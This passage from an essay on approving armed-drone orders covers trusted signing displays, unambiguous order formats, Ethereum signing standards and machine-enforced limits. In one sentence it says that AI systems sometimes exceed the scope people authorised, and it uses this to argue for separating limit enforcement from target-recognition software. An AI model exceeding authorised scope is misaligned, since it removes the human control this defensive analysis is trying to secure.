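One option is a bigger trusted screen. The Hewlett-Packard design works with a normal monitor, which could show the order in about 13 pages of 450 words. The user signs each page separately, and the digest of each new page also covers the signature on the previous one, so nobody could insert, remove or reorder pages without detection. Proudler and colleagues also suggest printing "Page x of y" on each page, so that a reader would notice if the end were missing. The ten-second countdown would have to be removed, because a 450-word page takes nearly two minutes to read. The approver can't safely read it in advance, because the controller freezes the image only after the request to sign.

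The staff could also divide the order among several signers. In an example that Kubbilun and colleagues built, a technician signed an invoice for the delivery, a salesperson signed for the prices and the customer's details, and the invoice department signed the whole document. Their viewer drew a box around each person's part to show who had signed what. Similarly, a lawyer might sign the section on permitted targets and an airspace officer the section on routes. Each would have less to read and would know more about the subject. But the approver who signed the whole order would still need 25 minutes or would have to rely on the other signers.

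The best solution for a small device is to separate the text for people from the instructions for machines. The executing system would receive only the short six-part order, which the approver would read in full on the trusted display. The 6,000-word document would remain as supporting material for the staff. The short order could include a hash of the long document so that investigators could tell which version it came from. The approver wouldn't need to understand the hash, because the executing system would take no instructions from the long document.

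This depends on what the staff put into the short order. If page nine of the long document forbids strikes near a hospital and nobody adds that restriction to the short order as a field, the approver won't see it on the device and the drones won't receive it. The hardware will still have worked as designed, because the approver's screen, the signature and the drones' instructions will all match.

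For the short order, the device provides strong evidence of what the approver signed, because the text on the protected screen and the signed data came from the same copy. This assumes that nobody has tampered with the device or its software. For the long order, the device can give the same assurance about each of the 180 screens, but it can't make anyone read them. Its record of times could at least expose an approver who obviously hadn't, such as one who went through all 180 screens in 90 seconds, or half a second per screen.

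## The case for orders that can be read only one way

An accurate screen is little help if the text on it has two meanings. Suppose a British officer reads "04/12/2026, 06:00 to 09:00" in a drone order on a secure device and signs it. The executing system receives exactly those characters. The officer meant 4 December in local time, but the software reads the date as 12 April or the time as UTC. The drones then have a different order from the one the officer meant to give, even though the device worked correctly and nobody tampered with anything.

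People who want a stricter language for orders think a secure display solves only part of the problem. They would define every field in advance and make both the screen and the executing system use those definitions. Much of their evidence comes from office documents, where researchers found ways to change what a signed file appeared to mean without invalidating its signature.

### Signed files with more than one meaning

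A text file usually contains a number for each character, and a font on the reader's computer supplies the shape. If two computers have different fonts with the same name, the same number can appear as a different character on each. Alsaid and Mitchell report that in 2002 Josang and colleagues used this to give a single document different meanings on different computers. A font that draws an 8 where the file contains a 3 could change the limit on munitions that a reader sees.

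PDF/A, a version of PDF for archives, now requires each file to include its own fonts, so every reader sees the same shapes and a signature on the file covers the fonts too. But a dishonest author can still embed a font that draws the wrong shape for a character. People would then read 8 where software that extracts the text gets 3, which is a serious problem if a person approves the order and a machine carries it out.

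Alsaid and Mitchell study documents in which the author has embedded a small program, such as a macro, that later changes the displayed text. Kain and colleagues had already given examples in Word, Excel, PDF and web pages. Alsaid and Mitchell find a drawback in each remedy they consider. Switching off the embedded programs makes some documents useless. Plain text is safe, but few other formats are. A signing program could remove active content from a document, but it would need to understand every format, and the owners of proprietary formats often change them. Signing a picture of the document, as in the Hewlett-Packard design, works well but uses more bandwidth.

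Alsaid and Mitchell's own proposal is to have the program that created the document, such as Word, produce a static version for signing. The verifier's computer repeats the conversion and checks the signature against the result. They also describe an attack on this scheme, in which an attacker renames a Word file containing a hidden program so that it ends in .txt. The signing program passes the file to a text editor, which finds nothing to remove, and the user signs it. The attacker then restores the .doc ending, and the hidden program runs when the recipient opens the file in Word. Alsaid and Mitchell recommend that the signature also cover the file name, because the ending determines which program interprets the file.

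Software makers have since closed off some of these routes. Microsoft Office now blocks macros by default in files from the internet, and PDF/A forbids embedded scripts.

Signed PDFs had a different weakness. The format lets people add to a file after someone has signed it, so that a second person can sign or fill in a form. The additions go at the end and leave the signed bytes intact, so the viewer has to check whether they are harmless. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum showed that many popular viewers accepted harmful additions. In one attack, the author hid a second text in the document before the victim signed it and revealed that text afterwards, but the viewer still reported a valid signature. Adobe and other suppliers changed their viewers, but the format still allows additions. An order to drones doesn't need this feature, so its format could leave it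 out.

### Equivalent in meaning for every later reader

Lioy and colleagues tried to state what all these attacks violate. Their definition of WYSIWYS is:

F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

- **doc** is the string of bits that the signer signs and the verifier later receives.
- **F_S** is the whole sequence of transformations that turns those bits into what the signer sees. It depends on the display software, the fonts and settings such as the time zone.
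- **F_V** is the corresponding sequence for the verifier, who may use another computer and other software.
- **≡** means that the two results are equivalent in meaning.

The condition must hold whenever anyone verifies the signature, on any system and in any configuration. The two presentations may look different. Lioy and colleagues give the example of a faxed order, which is still good if the copy is blurred, provided the recipient can confirm that the text is complete and unambiguous.

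A signature check can't detect a breach of this condition, because it establishes only that both sides have the same doc, and the breach comes from a difference between F_S and F_V. If the time window in the drone order read only "06:00 to 09:00", an approver whose local time is three hours ahead of UTC would take this to mean 03:00 to 06:00 UTC. A system that assumes UTC would start at 06:00 UTC, just as the approver's intended window closed. Map references can be ambiguous too. A latitude of "48.30" could mean 48.30 degrees or 48 degrees and 30 minutes (48.5 degrees), and the two readings are about 22 kilometres apart.

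The definition compares what people see, but the drones act without viewing a presentation. For an order, a more useful condition would be F_S(doc) ≡ E(doc), where E(doc) is everything the executing system will treat as permitted. This condition is harder to test because it compares a sentence on a screen with the behaviour of a program. It can also stop being true after the approver signs. If the approver signs at 05:35 and the drones receive a software update at 05:50, E may change while doc and the signature stay the same.

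The condition is even harder to meet when orders are written in prose. If the executing system uses a language model to read an order, it may interpret the same sentence differently from one run to the next, so there would be no single E(doc) to compare with the screen. Labelled fields with fixed definitions at least avoid this problem.

Lioy and colleagues suggested describing F_S and F_V as mathematical functions and working out which properties would guarantee equivalence, but did not do this in their short paper. Most practical work has had the narrower aim of making everyone interpret the signed data using the same instructions.

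### Signing the display instructions too

The W3C, which sets technical standards for the web, has a rule in its standard for signing XML that people should sign only what they have "seen", including what they heard or otherwise perceived. If a signature is meant to express someone's consent, it should secure the information that person received as exactly as is practical. People can sign the data together with whatever affects its appearance, such as filters and stylesheets (files of instructions for displaying a type of document), instead of signing an image of the screen.

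Another rule is that the recipient should act on the version of the data that the signature covers, not an earlier one. The W3C describes a signing process that converts all letters to capitals before it calculates the digest. An attacker could then change a small letter to a capital without invalidating the signature. If an order used m for metres and M for nautical miles, a radius of 500 m could become 500 M, which is 926 kilometres. The signature check would pass, and a system that used the text as it was before conversion would apply the larger radius.

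Scheibelhofer designed a system around signed stylesheets. Formats such as PDF and Word mix a document's content with instructions for its appearance, so an author can easily hide a clause in white text on a white background. In Scheibelhofer's system, the document contains only data. A separate file, the schema, defines which fields that type of document may have, and a stylesheet turns the fields into text for a particular kind of screen. A trusted body signs both. Before displaying a document, the software checks that it fits a signed schema and that a signed stylesheet exists for the device.

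Scheibelhofer's example is a sales contract. A ministry defines the fields of a valid contract and issues a certified stylesheet. Anyone can then draw up a contract in that form, but nobody, including the person who wrote it, can influence how it looks. In the same way, a defence ministry could define the fields of a strike order, and a staff officer drafting one could not put a restriction in tiny print or leave it off the screen.

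The design requires a stylesheet for each combination of document type and device. Three types of order and four kinds of screen would need twelve stylesheets, and those for the same type of order would all have to convey the same meaning. Scheibelhofer considers whether showing the raw data would avoid the problem, but he points out that this is also an interpretation, because somebody has to decide that a 1 on the screen stands for a set bit, and that most users couldn't read the data.

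### Typed data

Cryptocurrency developers ran into the same difficulty when they asked people to sign instructions for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Wallets used to show these messages as an unreadable string of characters. In *EIP 712*, Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans proposed a standard for signing data in named fields on Ethereum, the largest blockchain of this kind.

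A computer has to convert the fields to bytes before it can hash them, and Bloemen and colleagues set two conditions for this conversion. It must be deterministic, meaning that the same message always produces the same bytes, since otherwise a valid signature might fail the check. It must also be injective, meaning that different messages never produce the same bytes, so that a signature on one message isn't also valid for another.

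For a message *m*, the signer signs the digest

H(prefix ‖ domain ‖ H(type ‖ values))

where ‖ joins strings together. The prefix is two fixed bytes that distinguish these messages from other things a wallet might sign. "Type" is itself a hash, calculated from a line of text that lists the name and kind of every field. "Values" are the contents of those fields, in the same order. "Domain" identifies the application for which the message is intended.

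Including field names prevents a kind of confusion that had already happened on Ethereum. Two common standards for digital assets both had a transfer instruction with an address and a number, but the number was an amount in one standard and the serial number of a unique item in the other. A transfer of "5" could mean five coins or item number five. The drone order's target class and munition limit would be just as easy to confuse in a bare list of numbers.

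A typed version of the order might start from this definition:

`StrikeOrder(uint64 orderNumber,uint32[] droneIds,Point[] area,uint64 startUtc,uint64 endUtc,uint16 targetClass,uint8 maxMunitionsWholeForce,address recallAuthority)Point(int32 latMicrodegrees,int32 lonMicrodegrees)`

Terms such as `uint8` specify the kind of number. The field names settle several of the earlier questions by specifying that times are in UTC, coordinates are in millionths of a degree, and the limit of eight munitions applies to the whole force. If someone changed `maxMunitionsWholeForce` to `maxMunitionsPerDrone`, the hash would change and the signature would fail verification.

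The domain could separate exercises from operations. An order signed for a training range would then be invalid for the live force, even if every other field were identical. The standard doesn't prevent anyone from sending a valid message twice, so the definition includes an order number.

A machine may be able to read typed data in only one way, yet the data can still mean little to the person who signs it. *Implement EIP-7730 today*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the example of the 2025 theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The attackers changed a destination address and switched a field called "operation" from 0 to 1. A 0 meant an ordinary call to another program, while a 1 let that program run with the powers of Bybit's own wallet. The signers probably saw the data arranged in fields, but few people would have known what the 1 meant.

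### Clear Signing and its descriptors

In May 2026 a group of wallet makers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched Clear Signing, an open standard meant to replace such codes with readable text. The foundation's announcement, *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026), names WYSIWYS as the goal. The standard is based on ERC-7730, a file format that Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024) proposed in February 2024. A file in this format, called a descriptor, contains instructions for turning the data that the user signs into text, without changing the data itself.

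The current text of the format, which Ethereum Improvement Proposals publishes, describes what a wallet should do:

1. Check that the descriptor applies to this transaction. Each descriptor lists the programs it covers and the networks they run on, and the wallet must not use it for any others.
2. Find the entry for the function that the transaction calls. If there is none, the wallet should show a warning such as "Unknown function" and the raw data.
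3. Split the data into fields.
4. Convert each field as the descriptor directs. It might turn a number into a date, for example, or an amount in the smallest unit of a currency into ordinary units.
5. Show the purpose of the transaction, such as "Send", and the labelled fields.

In an example from Trail of Bits, a wallet without a descriptor might show `amountIn: 500000000000000000` and `deadline: 1715157000`. With a descriptor, it could show that the user is about to swap 0.5 ETH for at least 800 USDC and that the offer expires at 8:30 on 8 May 2024.

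A descriptor can also hold a table that turns codes into words. The format's example, for the interest rate on a loan, turns 1 into "stable" and 2 into "variable". The signing device's table of target classes could work the same way, turning 14 into "radar vehicles".

Some of its other features would need care in an order. A descriptor can mark a field as never visible, which might make sense for a technical number but could also hide a change to the target. A safer option hides a field only if its value is on an approved list and otherwise raises an error. Dates can also be misread. The specification's example displays the number 1709191632 as 08:27:12 on 29 February 2024, without giving a time zone. That would be the correct time in Paris, but in UTC it is 07:27:12. In the drone order, the same mistake would shift the start by an hour, a third of the time allowed for the attack.

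### Who vouches for the descriptor

The descriptor accompanies the transaction, but the signature doesn't cover it. Bruikman explains that this lets the system support existing applications as well as new ones, since developers don't have to change programs that are already running. But the user then has to trust whoever wrote and checked the descriptor, because even a secure wallet with a trustworthy screen would display false text if the descriptor were false.

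The proposal *ERC-8176* gives the example of a descriptor that hides how much money the user is allowing someone else to spend. Such a descriptor could look technically valid and still trick people. The check in step 1 does not prevent this, because it confirms that the descriptor belongs to the right program but not that its labels are accurate.

ERC-8176 lets outside parties, such as auditors and wallet makers, sign a statement that a descriptor is correct. The original proposal put these signatures in the descriptor file itself, but *Introduction to ERC-7730*, by working group member Sourcify, describes separate attestations made through an existing Ethereum service. Anyone can submit a descriptor to the public registry, and Sourcify stresses that being listed there doesn't mean a descriptor is safe. Each wallet decides whose attestations to accept. For example, it could require approval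 from both the wallet maker Ledger and the security firm Cyfrin before using a descriptor.

An attestation can also go out of date. In the discussion of ERC-8176, one participant points out that an auditor checks a descriptor at one moment, but the owners of a program may later change what it does. The descriptor would then be inaccurate but still approved. Auditors can revoke an attestation, but somebody has to notice the change first. In the separate discussion *EIP-7730*, one participant thinks it is enough for a wallet to refuse clear signing when it finds no valid attestation. Another wants a special status for descriptors that reviewers have removed as malicious, so that wallets can distinguish a known danger from an unchecked file.

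Drones would have the same problem. If a software update changed which vehicles the drones put in class 14, the descriptor would still display "radar vehicles", and its attestations would stay valid until somebody revoked them.

### Signing the order and the descriptor together

Ethereum's designers left the descriptor outside the signature partly because so many programs already existed. An armed force that was designing a new format for orders could include it. If M is the order and D is the descriptor, the device could calculate

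s = Sign(SK, H(H(M) ‖ H(D)))

The executing system would check the signature and check that D was on a list of approved descriptors. This follows the W3C's advice to sign both the data and whatever affects its presentation.

Suppose an attacker replaces the descriptor on the device with one that divides the munition limit by ten. An order for eighty munitions would appear on the screen as eight. If the signature covered only the order, it would be valid and the drones could fire eighty. With the combined signature, the executing system would detect the unapproved descriptor and reject the order. This works as long as the device is otherwise intact and hashes the descriptor it actually used.

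The combined signature would also let investigators retrieve the exact descriptor a year later and reproduce the approver's screen, even if the force had since changed its labels. If the staff had replaced "radar vehicles" with "air-defence radars", for example, nobody could claim that the approver had seen the newer words.

It would not reveal a mistake in an approved descriptor. The approver can't be expected to read the file, so the armed force would need people to test it. The manufacturer of the drones would probably write the first version, since it knows what the fields do, but an independent test office and a lawyer should also have to approve it. Testers could send sample orders to a simulated force and compare its behaviour with the text on the screen. For example, they could check that the limit of eight stops the ninth munition, counted across all twelve drones.

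The descriptor also governs only the display. The executing system interprets the fields with its own code, and a programmer could write that code assuming that the limit applies to each drone. The best protection is for both programs to use the same written definitions and for the tests to cover both.

### Military order languages

Armed forces have used standard message formats for decades. In the US Message Text Format and the similar NATO system, each line of a message begins with a code word and contains fields separated by slashes. The standard specifies what each field may contain. Times are usually written as date-time groups such as 040600ZDEC26, in which Z means UTC and DEC prevents the confusion of 4 December with April 12 that 04/12 could cause. A nuclear order leaves even less to interpret, because it refers to an attack that planners have already defined.

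These formats also allow free text for staff remarks and explanations. People find this useful, but it lets ambiguity back in. If a remark says "avoid the hospital if possible", a person will understand roughly what the author wants. A program would have to ignore the remark or guess how much risk to the hospital is acceptable. An order for machines should probably have no free text, or display it under a clear warning that the drones will not act on it.

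Researchers began developing Battle Management Language for the US Army around 2001 to express whole orders in a form that both people and computers could interpret. A task in the language states who must do what, where, when and why. One aim was to let commanders give orders to simulated forces without an operator having to retype them, and the designers also intended the language for robots. C2SIM, a standard that the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization approved in 2020, continued this work. It gives command systems, simulations and robotic systems common terms for exchanging orders and reports.

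A common language ensures that two systems use the same term for a task, but they may still carry it out differently. "Neutralise", for example, roughly means to make something ineffective for a time. A commander who orders a radar neutralised might expect the force to jam it, but another force might bomb it. Officers learn such distinctions from training and doctrine and can ask when they are unsure, whereas a program has only the definition its developers built in.

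Critics of strict formats would add that commanders sometimes want to leave room for interpretation. An officer who knows the purpose of an attack can respond sensibly when the situation changes, and a list of fields may not express that purpose. Battle Management Language has a place for the reason behind a task, but software can't necessarily use it as an experienced officer would. This is a good argument against reducing every military order to fields, but it is weaker when applied to the part that authorises drones to fire, because the approver would want to know exactly what that part permits.

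### The drone order in labelled fields

The table shows how the invented order might look in the typed format, with 4 December 2026 as its date. The last column lists questions that the field names and the descriptor leave open.

| Field | Data for the executing system | Text on the approver's screen | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Twelve serial numbers | "12 armed drones", with a list | Whether a spare may replace a drone that breaks down |
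| Area | Latitudes and longitudes | A boundary on a map | Whether the limit applies to the drone, the target or the blast |
| Time | 1796364000 to 1796374800 | "4 December 2026, 06:00 to 09:00 UTC" | Whether a munition launched at 08:59 may land after 09:00 |
| Targets | 14 | "Radar vehicles only" | What counts as a radar vehicle |
| Munitions | 8 | "At most 8 for the whole force" | Whether a munition that fails to explode counts |
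| Recall | The recall authority's key | "Recall: Joint Operations Centre" | What happens to munitions already in flight |

Engineers could write down answers to most of these questions. The definition could state that every munition must land inside the area before the end time, and that each launch counts towards the limit. The screen could show the most important rules next to the relevant fields. The approver would then know what the words meant, and the test office could check that the drones followed the rules.

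"Radar vehicles" is different because a drone would typically find its targets with recognition software that has learned from examples. Class 14 consists of whatever that software puts in it, including any vehicles it recognises by mistake. A written definition such as "a vehicle that carries an air-defence radar" would show the approver what the developers wanted, but the software might still select a lorry with a weather radar. No descriptor can make the definition equivalent to the class, because the class depends on how the software responds to each new image.

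The order could include a hash of the recognition software, so that the approval would cover only one version and the drones would reject the order after an update. The screen could then show "radar vehicles, as identified by version 7", along with that version's test results. This would give the approver a more accurate description, although test results from one landscape may not apply in another.

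The staff could also replace the class with a list of individual vehicles, each with a photograph and a position. The approver would then know exactly which vehicles the order covered. The drones would still have to recognise the listed vehicles, but they would no longer have to determine what counted as a radar vehicle. However, mobile radars often move to avoid attack. If the staff photographed them at 04:00, some could have moved by 06:00, and the drones would not have permission to attack any new ones that had arrived since.

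## The case for signing limits that machines enforce

An approver often can't know when signing which vehicles the force will attack, because the radars are mobile. Supporters of enforced limits think the approver shouldn't have to predict this. The approver would sign limits on the outcome, such as an area and a maximum number of munitions, and a separate mechanism would block anything outside them.

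A signed limit works much like the balance on a prepaid card. Someone who lends out a card with $50 on it knows they can't lose more than $50, whatever the borrower buys. A trusted display and a precise language help an approver understand an instruction before it runs, and a limit still applies if the instruction then does something nobody foresaw. The mechanism that enforces the limit has to be separate from the software that picks the targets, because AI systems sometimes exceed the scope people have authorized. Directive 3000.09 already calls for limits on time and area, and this proposal would put them in the signed order.

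### How EIP-7906 cancels an unwanted result

Ethereum's developers have probably produced the most detailed version of the idea. Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues (2025), in *EIP-7906*, propose that users attach a check to a transaction. A user who calls a program on the blockchain can rarely work out everything the program will do, and can't restrict it after signing. The draft builds on a planned type of transaction made up of parts called frames, which run in order:

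1. The first frames confirm that the sender authorized the transaction and collect the fee.
2. The next frames do what the user asked for, such as making a payment or a trade.
3. One or more final frames, called ASSERT frames, run a checking program. The program is read-only, so it can't move money or alter any records.
4. The program uses a new instruction, TXTRACE, to read what changed between the start of the transaction and the end of step 2. It can compare balances, stored data and program code before and after. It can also read events, which are messages that programs record as they run.
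5. If the check passes, the changes stand. If it fails, the network cancels everything in step 2. The blockchain records the failure, and whoever paid the fee doesn't get back the part that covers the work already done.

The fee stands because an attacker could otherwise make the network do a great deal of work for nothing.

Forshtat and colleagues have changed the design several times. The first version offered a fixed set of restrictions. By the summer of 2026, the final frames were called POST_TX, and an instruction called TXDIFF could look up a single value. The current draft renames the frames and drops TXDIFF.

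In the discussion thread on *EIP-7906*, Forshtat suggests a rule for simple payments that the payer's balance falls by some amount, the recipient's rises by the same amount, and nothing else changes. Suppose Ana has 1,000 tokens and wants to pay a shop 100, but a dishonest website adds an instruction that lets a stranger spend her other 900. The check can catch the added instruction because the rule allows no other changes.

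| Record | Before | After | Within Ana's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's tokens | 1,000 | 900 | Yes |
| The shop's tokens | 5,000 | 5,100 | Yes |
| Tokens the stranger may take from Ana | 0 | 900 | No |

The checking program finds three changes in the token's records instead of two, and the network cancels all of them. Ana has 1,000 tokens again and has lost only the fee. A check on the two balances alone would have passed, and the stranger could have taken the 900 tokens the next day. (A real rule would also have to allow for the fee and for the counter that numbers Ana's transactions.)

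Many wallets already simulate a transaction before the user signs it, but conditions can change before the transaction runs. One participant in the thread described attacks in which a dishonest site waits for a safe-looking simulation and then alters the conditions. Another suggested that the companies that pass transactions to the network could do the checking. Forshtat replied that an attacker could send the signed transaction through a company that doesn't check. Under the draft, every computer that processes the transaction would enforce the rule.

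Similar checks are already in use on Solana, another blockchain. The wallet company Phantom warns developers that it may add them to a transaction, which then fails if the conditions aren't met.

Ethereum has not adopted EIP-7906. Beiko, Stokes and colleagues (2025), in *EIP-8081*, list it as "considered for inclusion" in Hegotá, a future upgrade that had no activation date as of mid-November 2026. *Hegotá is for Hardness*, by the team behind Geth, one of the main programs for running Ethereum, puts it in the top tier and calls it one of the most critical security improvements. The Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) expects it to ship, though in a narrower form. The foundation's reviewers gave it an average score of 2.43, where 2 means "on the bubble" and 3 means "expected to ship", and a working session then settled on 3. In October the foundation still described the draft as one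 possible approach.

### The harmful change that nobody listed

One participant in the thread works on wallets such as Safe, which several people can control together. These wallets can already run a program called a guard, which records selected values before a transaction and compares them afterwards. Whoever writes the guard has to list the assets, permissions and settings to watch, and the participant complained that "the attacks tend to be the ones nobody thought to put on the list". The participant supports EIP-7906 because it would reveal every change. Forshtat replied that this was one of the proposal's main purposes, and that the proposal would give users a "bulletproof guarantee" against unintended consequences.

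The draft answers the objection with rules like Ana's, which list what may happen and reject everything else, whereas a guard lists what to watch. Such a rule would probably have helped Bybit, whose signers approved a transaction that replaced the program controlling their wallet. A rule that allowed no change to that program would have cancelled the replacement, if the attackers had been unable to remove the rule. The draft doesn't require a transaction to include a check, so the owner must set up the account to refuse any transaction without one. The checking program must also be one that nobody can alter.

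"Bulletproof" is still too strong. Ana's rule works because a payment changes only a few predictable records. Some trading programs choose a route through several exchanges at the last moment, so nobody can list the affected records in advance. Forshtat conceded that such trades couldn't use a "nothing else" rule and guessed that they were a small share of all trades, but another participant thought they might be more common. A trader could still require that at most 0.5 ETH leave the account and at least 800 USDC arrive. But somebody would have to decide which other changes are harmless, and they could miss a harmful one.

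Forshtat and colleagues are more cautious in the draft itself, where they call a false sense of security the main risk. They want people to treat an incomplete check as no better than no check. That seems too harsh, because a rule that caps a loss at 0.5 ETH is worth having even if it misses something else. They also list things that even a complete check can't control:

- **Earlier permissions.** If Ana let a stranger spend her tokens last month, the stranger can still do so in a separate transaction that doesn't carry her check.
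- **Later effects.** A withdrawal may wait in a queue, or a transfer may finish on another blockchain, after the check has run.
- **Changes before the transaction runs.** The "before" values come from the moment when the transaction starts, which may differ from what the signer saw.
- **The first frames.** The check can detect changes made there but can't undo them.
- **Manipulated comparisons.** If the check asks an exchange for the current price, the transaction may already have moved that price. Limits should therefore come from the signed data or from values recorded before the transaction.
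- **Overload.** A dishonest program can produce thousands of meaningless events so that the check exhausts its budget for computation. The system must then treat the check as failed.

### Which terms of the drone order a machine can check

A clock can check whether it is between 06:00 and 09:00 UTC, a position sensor can check whether a drone is inside the area, and a counter can stop the ninth munition. Each compares a measurement with a limit in the signed order. Engineers can test this comparison thoroughly, and its result doesn't depend on what led the drone to try to fire.

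No similar instrument can establish that a vehicle carries a radar. A receiver may detect radar signals, but the crew can switch the radar off, and a decoy can transmit the same signals. An order can require a score of at least 0.90 from recognition software, but the score only expresses the software's judgment as a number, and a misidentified vehicle may still score 0.97. It is even harder to check whether civilians are present, because a camera can't show who is inside a building, and a person on foot may be a soldier or a farmer.

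The staff can sometimes replace a judgment with a measurement. If they know where the hospital is, they can forbid any aim point within 500 metres of it. This limit won't protect patients the hospital has moved to a school, but a machine can enforce it without recognising a hospital.

Several of the draft's exceptions have military counterparts. This morning's limits would not bind drones still flying under last night's order, so the new order should cancel the old one explicitly. A munition that fails to explode may injure someone weeks after the last check.

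The programs that blockchain users deal with could propose the limits, but a participant in the thread pointed out that a dishonest program would propose permissive ones. Staff officers have a more innocent reason to do the same, because a generous boundary is less likely to block a strike they want. Forshtat suggests letting users add their own restrictions, such as a ban on moving a valuable asset. An approver's device could similarly let the approver shrink the area or reduce eight munitions to four on the spot, but the approver would have to send the order back to the staff to loosen anything.

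### Geofences, timers and interlocks

Engineers already build limits like these into machines. A *geofence* is a boundary in software that a vehicle must not cross. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, for years programmed its products to stay away from airports and other sensitive sites. Some owners found ways to remove the restriction, and in January 2025 DJI replaced most of it in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. A geofence on a military drone would need better protection against tampering by its maintainers, and any change to it should require a signature.

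A geofence also relies on accurate data about the vehicle's position. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas at Austin sent false GPS signals to a yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. The yacht turned off course while the chart on its bridge showed it sailing straight ahead. A drone that took its position only from GPS could likewise leave the permitted area without triggering its geofence.

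Timers can fail even when no enemy interferes with them. Some landmines contain a timer that should destroy them after a set period. A 1996 international protocol accepts that up to 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. It therefore also requires a backup, usually a battery that runs down, so that no more than one mine in a thousand still works after 120 days. An enforced limit on drones should probably also come with a stated maximum failure rate and a backup.

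An *interlock* prevents an action until certain conditions hold. In the First World War, fighter aircraft had machine guns that fired through the propeller, and a mechanical linkage let the guns fire only when no blade was in the way. The linkage checked the propeller's position before each round ignited, but a faulty cartridge could ignite a fraction of a second late, when a blade had moved into the line of fire. Some pilots shot holes in their own propellers as a result.

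An accident can also send an interlock the same signals as a deliberate action. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina with two hydrogen bombs on board. The breakup pulled out the same pins that a deliberate drop would have pulled, and one bomb went through most of its arming steps. An engineer at a US nuclear weapons laboratory later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

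The limit of eight munitions is easier to enforce, because the ground crew can do so by loading only eight. If all twelve drones need to carry munitions, a shared counter is risky when the enemy jams their radios. Two drones whose last update showed seven used could each fire, bringing the total to nine. Giving eight of the drones one release permit each before take-off would be safer, but a drone with a permit may find no target while a drone without one finds a radar.

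### Checking before each release

EIP-7906 can let a transaction run first and check the result afterwards, because the network can restore the old records. Even then, someone may lose money. In later posts in the *EIP-7906* thread, a participant describes a sponsor who pays Ana's fee in ETH and expects her to repay it in tokens. If Ana attaches a check she knows will fail, the network cancels her repayment but keeps the sponsor's ETH. Forshtat suggested putting the repayment in the first frames, which a failed check can't undo. The participant replied that Ethereum's public transaction queue would reject that arrangement.

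An explosion can't be undone, so the drones have to predict the result of each release and check the prediction before releasing the munition. For example, if every munition must land by 09:00:00 and one takes 40 seconds to reach its target, the drone must release it by 08:59:19, which allows for a clock error of up to one second.

The area needs a margin too. If the position could be wrong by 10 metres, the munition could miss its aim point by 5 metres, and fragments could travel 50 metres, the aim point must be at least 65 metres inside the boundary. These figures are illustrative, and real errors can exceed a stated maximum.

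A 65-metre margin doesn't protect against an enemy who shifts the drone's apparent position by two kilometres. This is the weakest part of the analogy with a ledger. TXTRACE reads the network's own records, which are what the check is supposed to protect. A drone can take the boundary from the signed order, but it has to estimate its position and surroundings from sensor signals, some of which an enemy can imitate. Forshtat and colleagues warn against comparing a result with values that the transaction could have changed, and the same caution should apply to any measurement that an enemy could have changed.

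Engineers can reduce this risk by using several kinds of sensor. An inertial unit estimates position from the drone's own movements, and a camera can compare the ground below with stored images. Neither needs a radio signal, though inertial estimates drift over time and cameras work poorly in cloud. If the sensors' position estimates differ by more than a preset distance, the interlock should block the release.

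Blocking also has drawbacks. Ana loses a small fee when the network cancels her payment. If the drones hold their fire because of jamming, the radars keep working and may help to shoot down aircraft whose crews were counting on the strike. Commanders will therefore want an override. The limit would be worthless if anyone at a console could override it, so an override should require a new signed order with its own bounds.

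Checking each release separately at least limits the consequences of a mistake. If the first munition hits the wrong vehicle and somebody notices, the recall authority can still stop the other seven. Some weapons also allow a later check. Operators of the Switchblade, a small American drone that carries its warhead into the target, can call off an attack shortly before impact.

### What the approver would see

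The trusted display should separate the limits that a mechanism enforces from the terms that depend on the drones' judgment. Otherwise "Radar vehicles only" would look as firm as "At most 8 munitions". With the same invented figures, the screen might show this beside the map:

| Term | What the approver reads | How the force applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Aim points at least 65 m inside the boundary | **Enforced** by position sensors before each release |
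| Hospital | No aim point within 500 m | **Enforced** by position sensors before each release |
| Time | 4 December 2026, 06:00 to 09:00 UTC; last release 08:59:19 | **Enforced** by a clock on each drone |
| Munitions | At most 8 for the whole force | **Enforced** by one release permit on each of 8 drones |
| Sensor failure | No release if the position sensors disagree | **Enforced** by the release interlock |
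| Targets | Radar vehicles, as identified by version 7 | **Not enforced**: recognition software decides |
| Civilians | Avoid harm to civilians | **Not enforced**: the drones can't reliably detect them |

Below the table, the screen could state the worst outcome that the limits permit: "This order allows up to 8 munitions anywhere inside the marked area, except near the hospital, even if every target is a mistake." If the approver would not accept that outcome for the town in the south of the area, they can exclude the town before signing.

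## The case that a faithful display cannot make approval meaningful

Suppose the approver reads that worst case, excludes the town and signs. Even if the device works, the wording is clear and the limits hold, sceptics doubt that a person has meaningfully controlled the attack. Some say the signature is weak evidence of what the approver agreed to. Others say that controlling a weapon takes much more than approving an order, or that the signature mainly helps investigators assign blame. A good reply to one of these arguments may not answer the others.

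### The computer signs, not the person

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2000), in *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures*, called it a mistake for the law to treat digital signatures as signatures. He had signed thousands of electronic documents without ever doing the calculation himself. With the e-mail program PGP, he chose a menu item, typed a passphrase and clicked "OK". He then had to take it on faith that the program had signed the message he intended and had not sent a copy of his key to someone else. His argument runs roughly like this:

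1. In law, a signature indicates that a person agreed to a document, or at least acknowledged it.
2. A valid digital signature proves only that the private key was in a computer when the computer calculated the signature.
3. To infer agreement, a judge must also assume that the owner entered the key and intended to sign this particular document. Schneier thinks the first assumption is a small step and the second a much larger one.
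4. An untrusted computer controls both what the owner sees and what the key signs, so the signature can't support the larger step.

Schneier imagines a signer called Alice telling a court that she never saw the document, and an expert witness confirming that this is possible.

A trusted display removes the fourth premise. Schneier himself proposed one, a small handheld computer with its own screen and keyboard, and said Alice's signatures would be as trustworthy as that computer. He warned that problems would remain because, for example, viewing a Word document requires the kind of software that lets viruses in. A short order in fixed fields avoids most of that difficulty. Schneier's argument is therefore good against signing on ordinary computers, but a secure signing device largely answers it.

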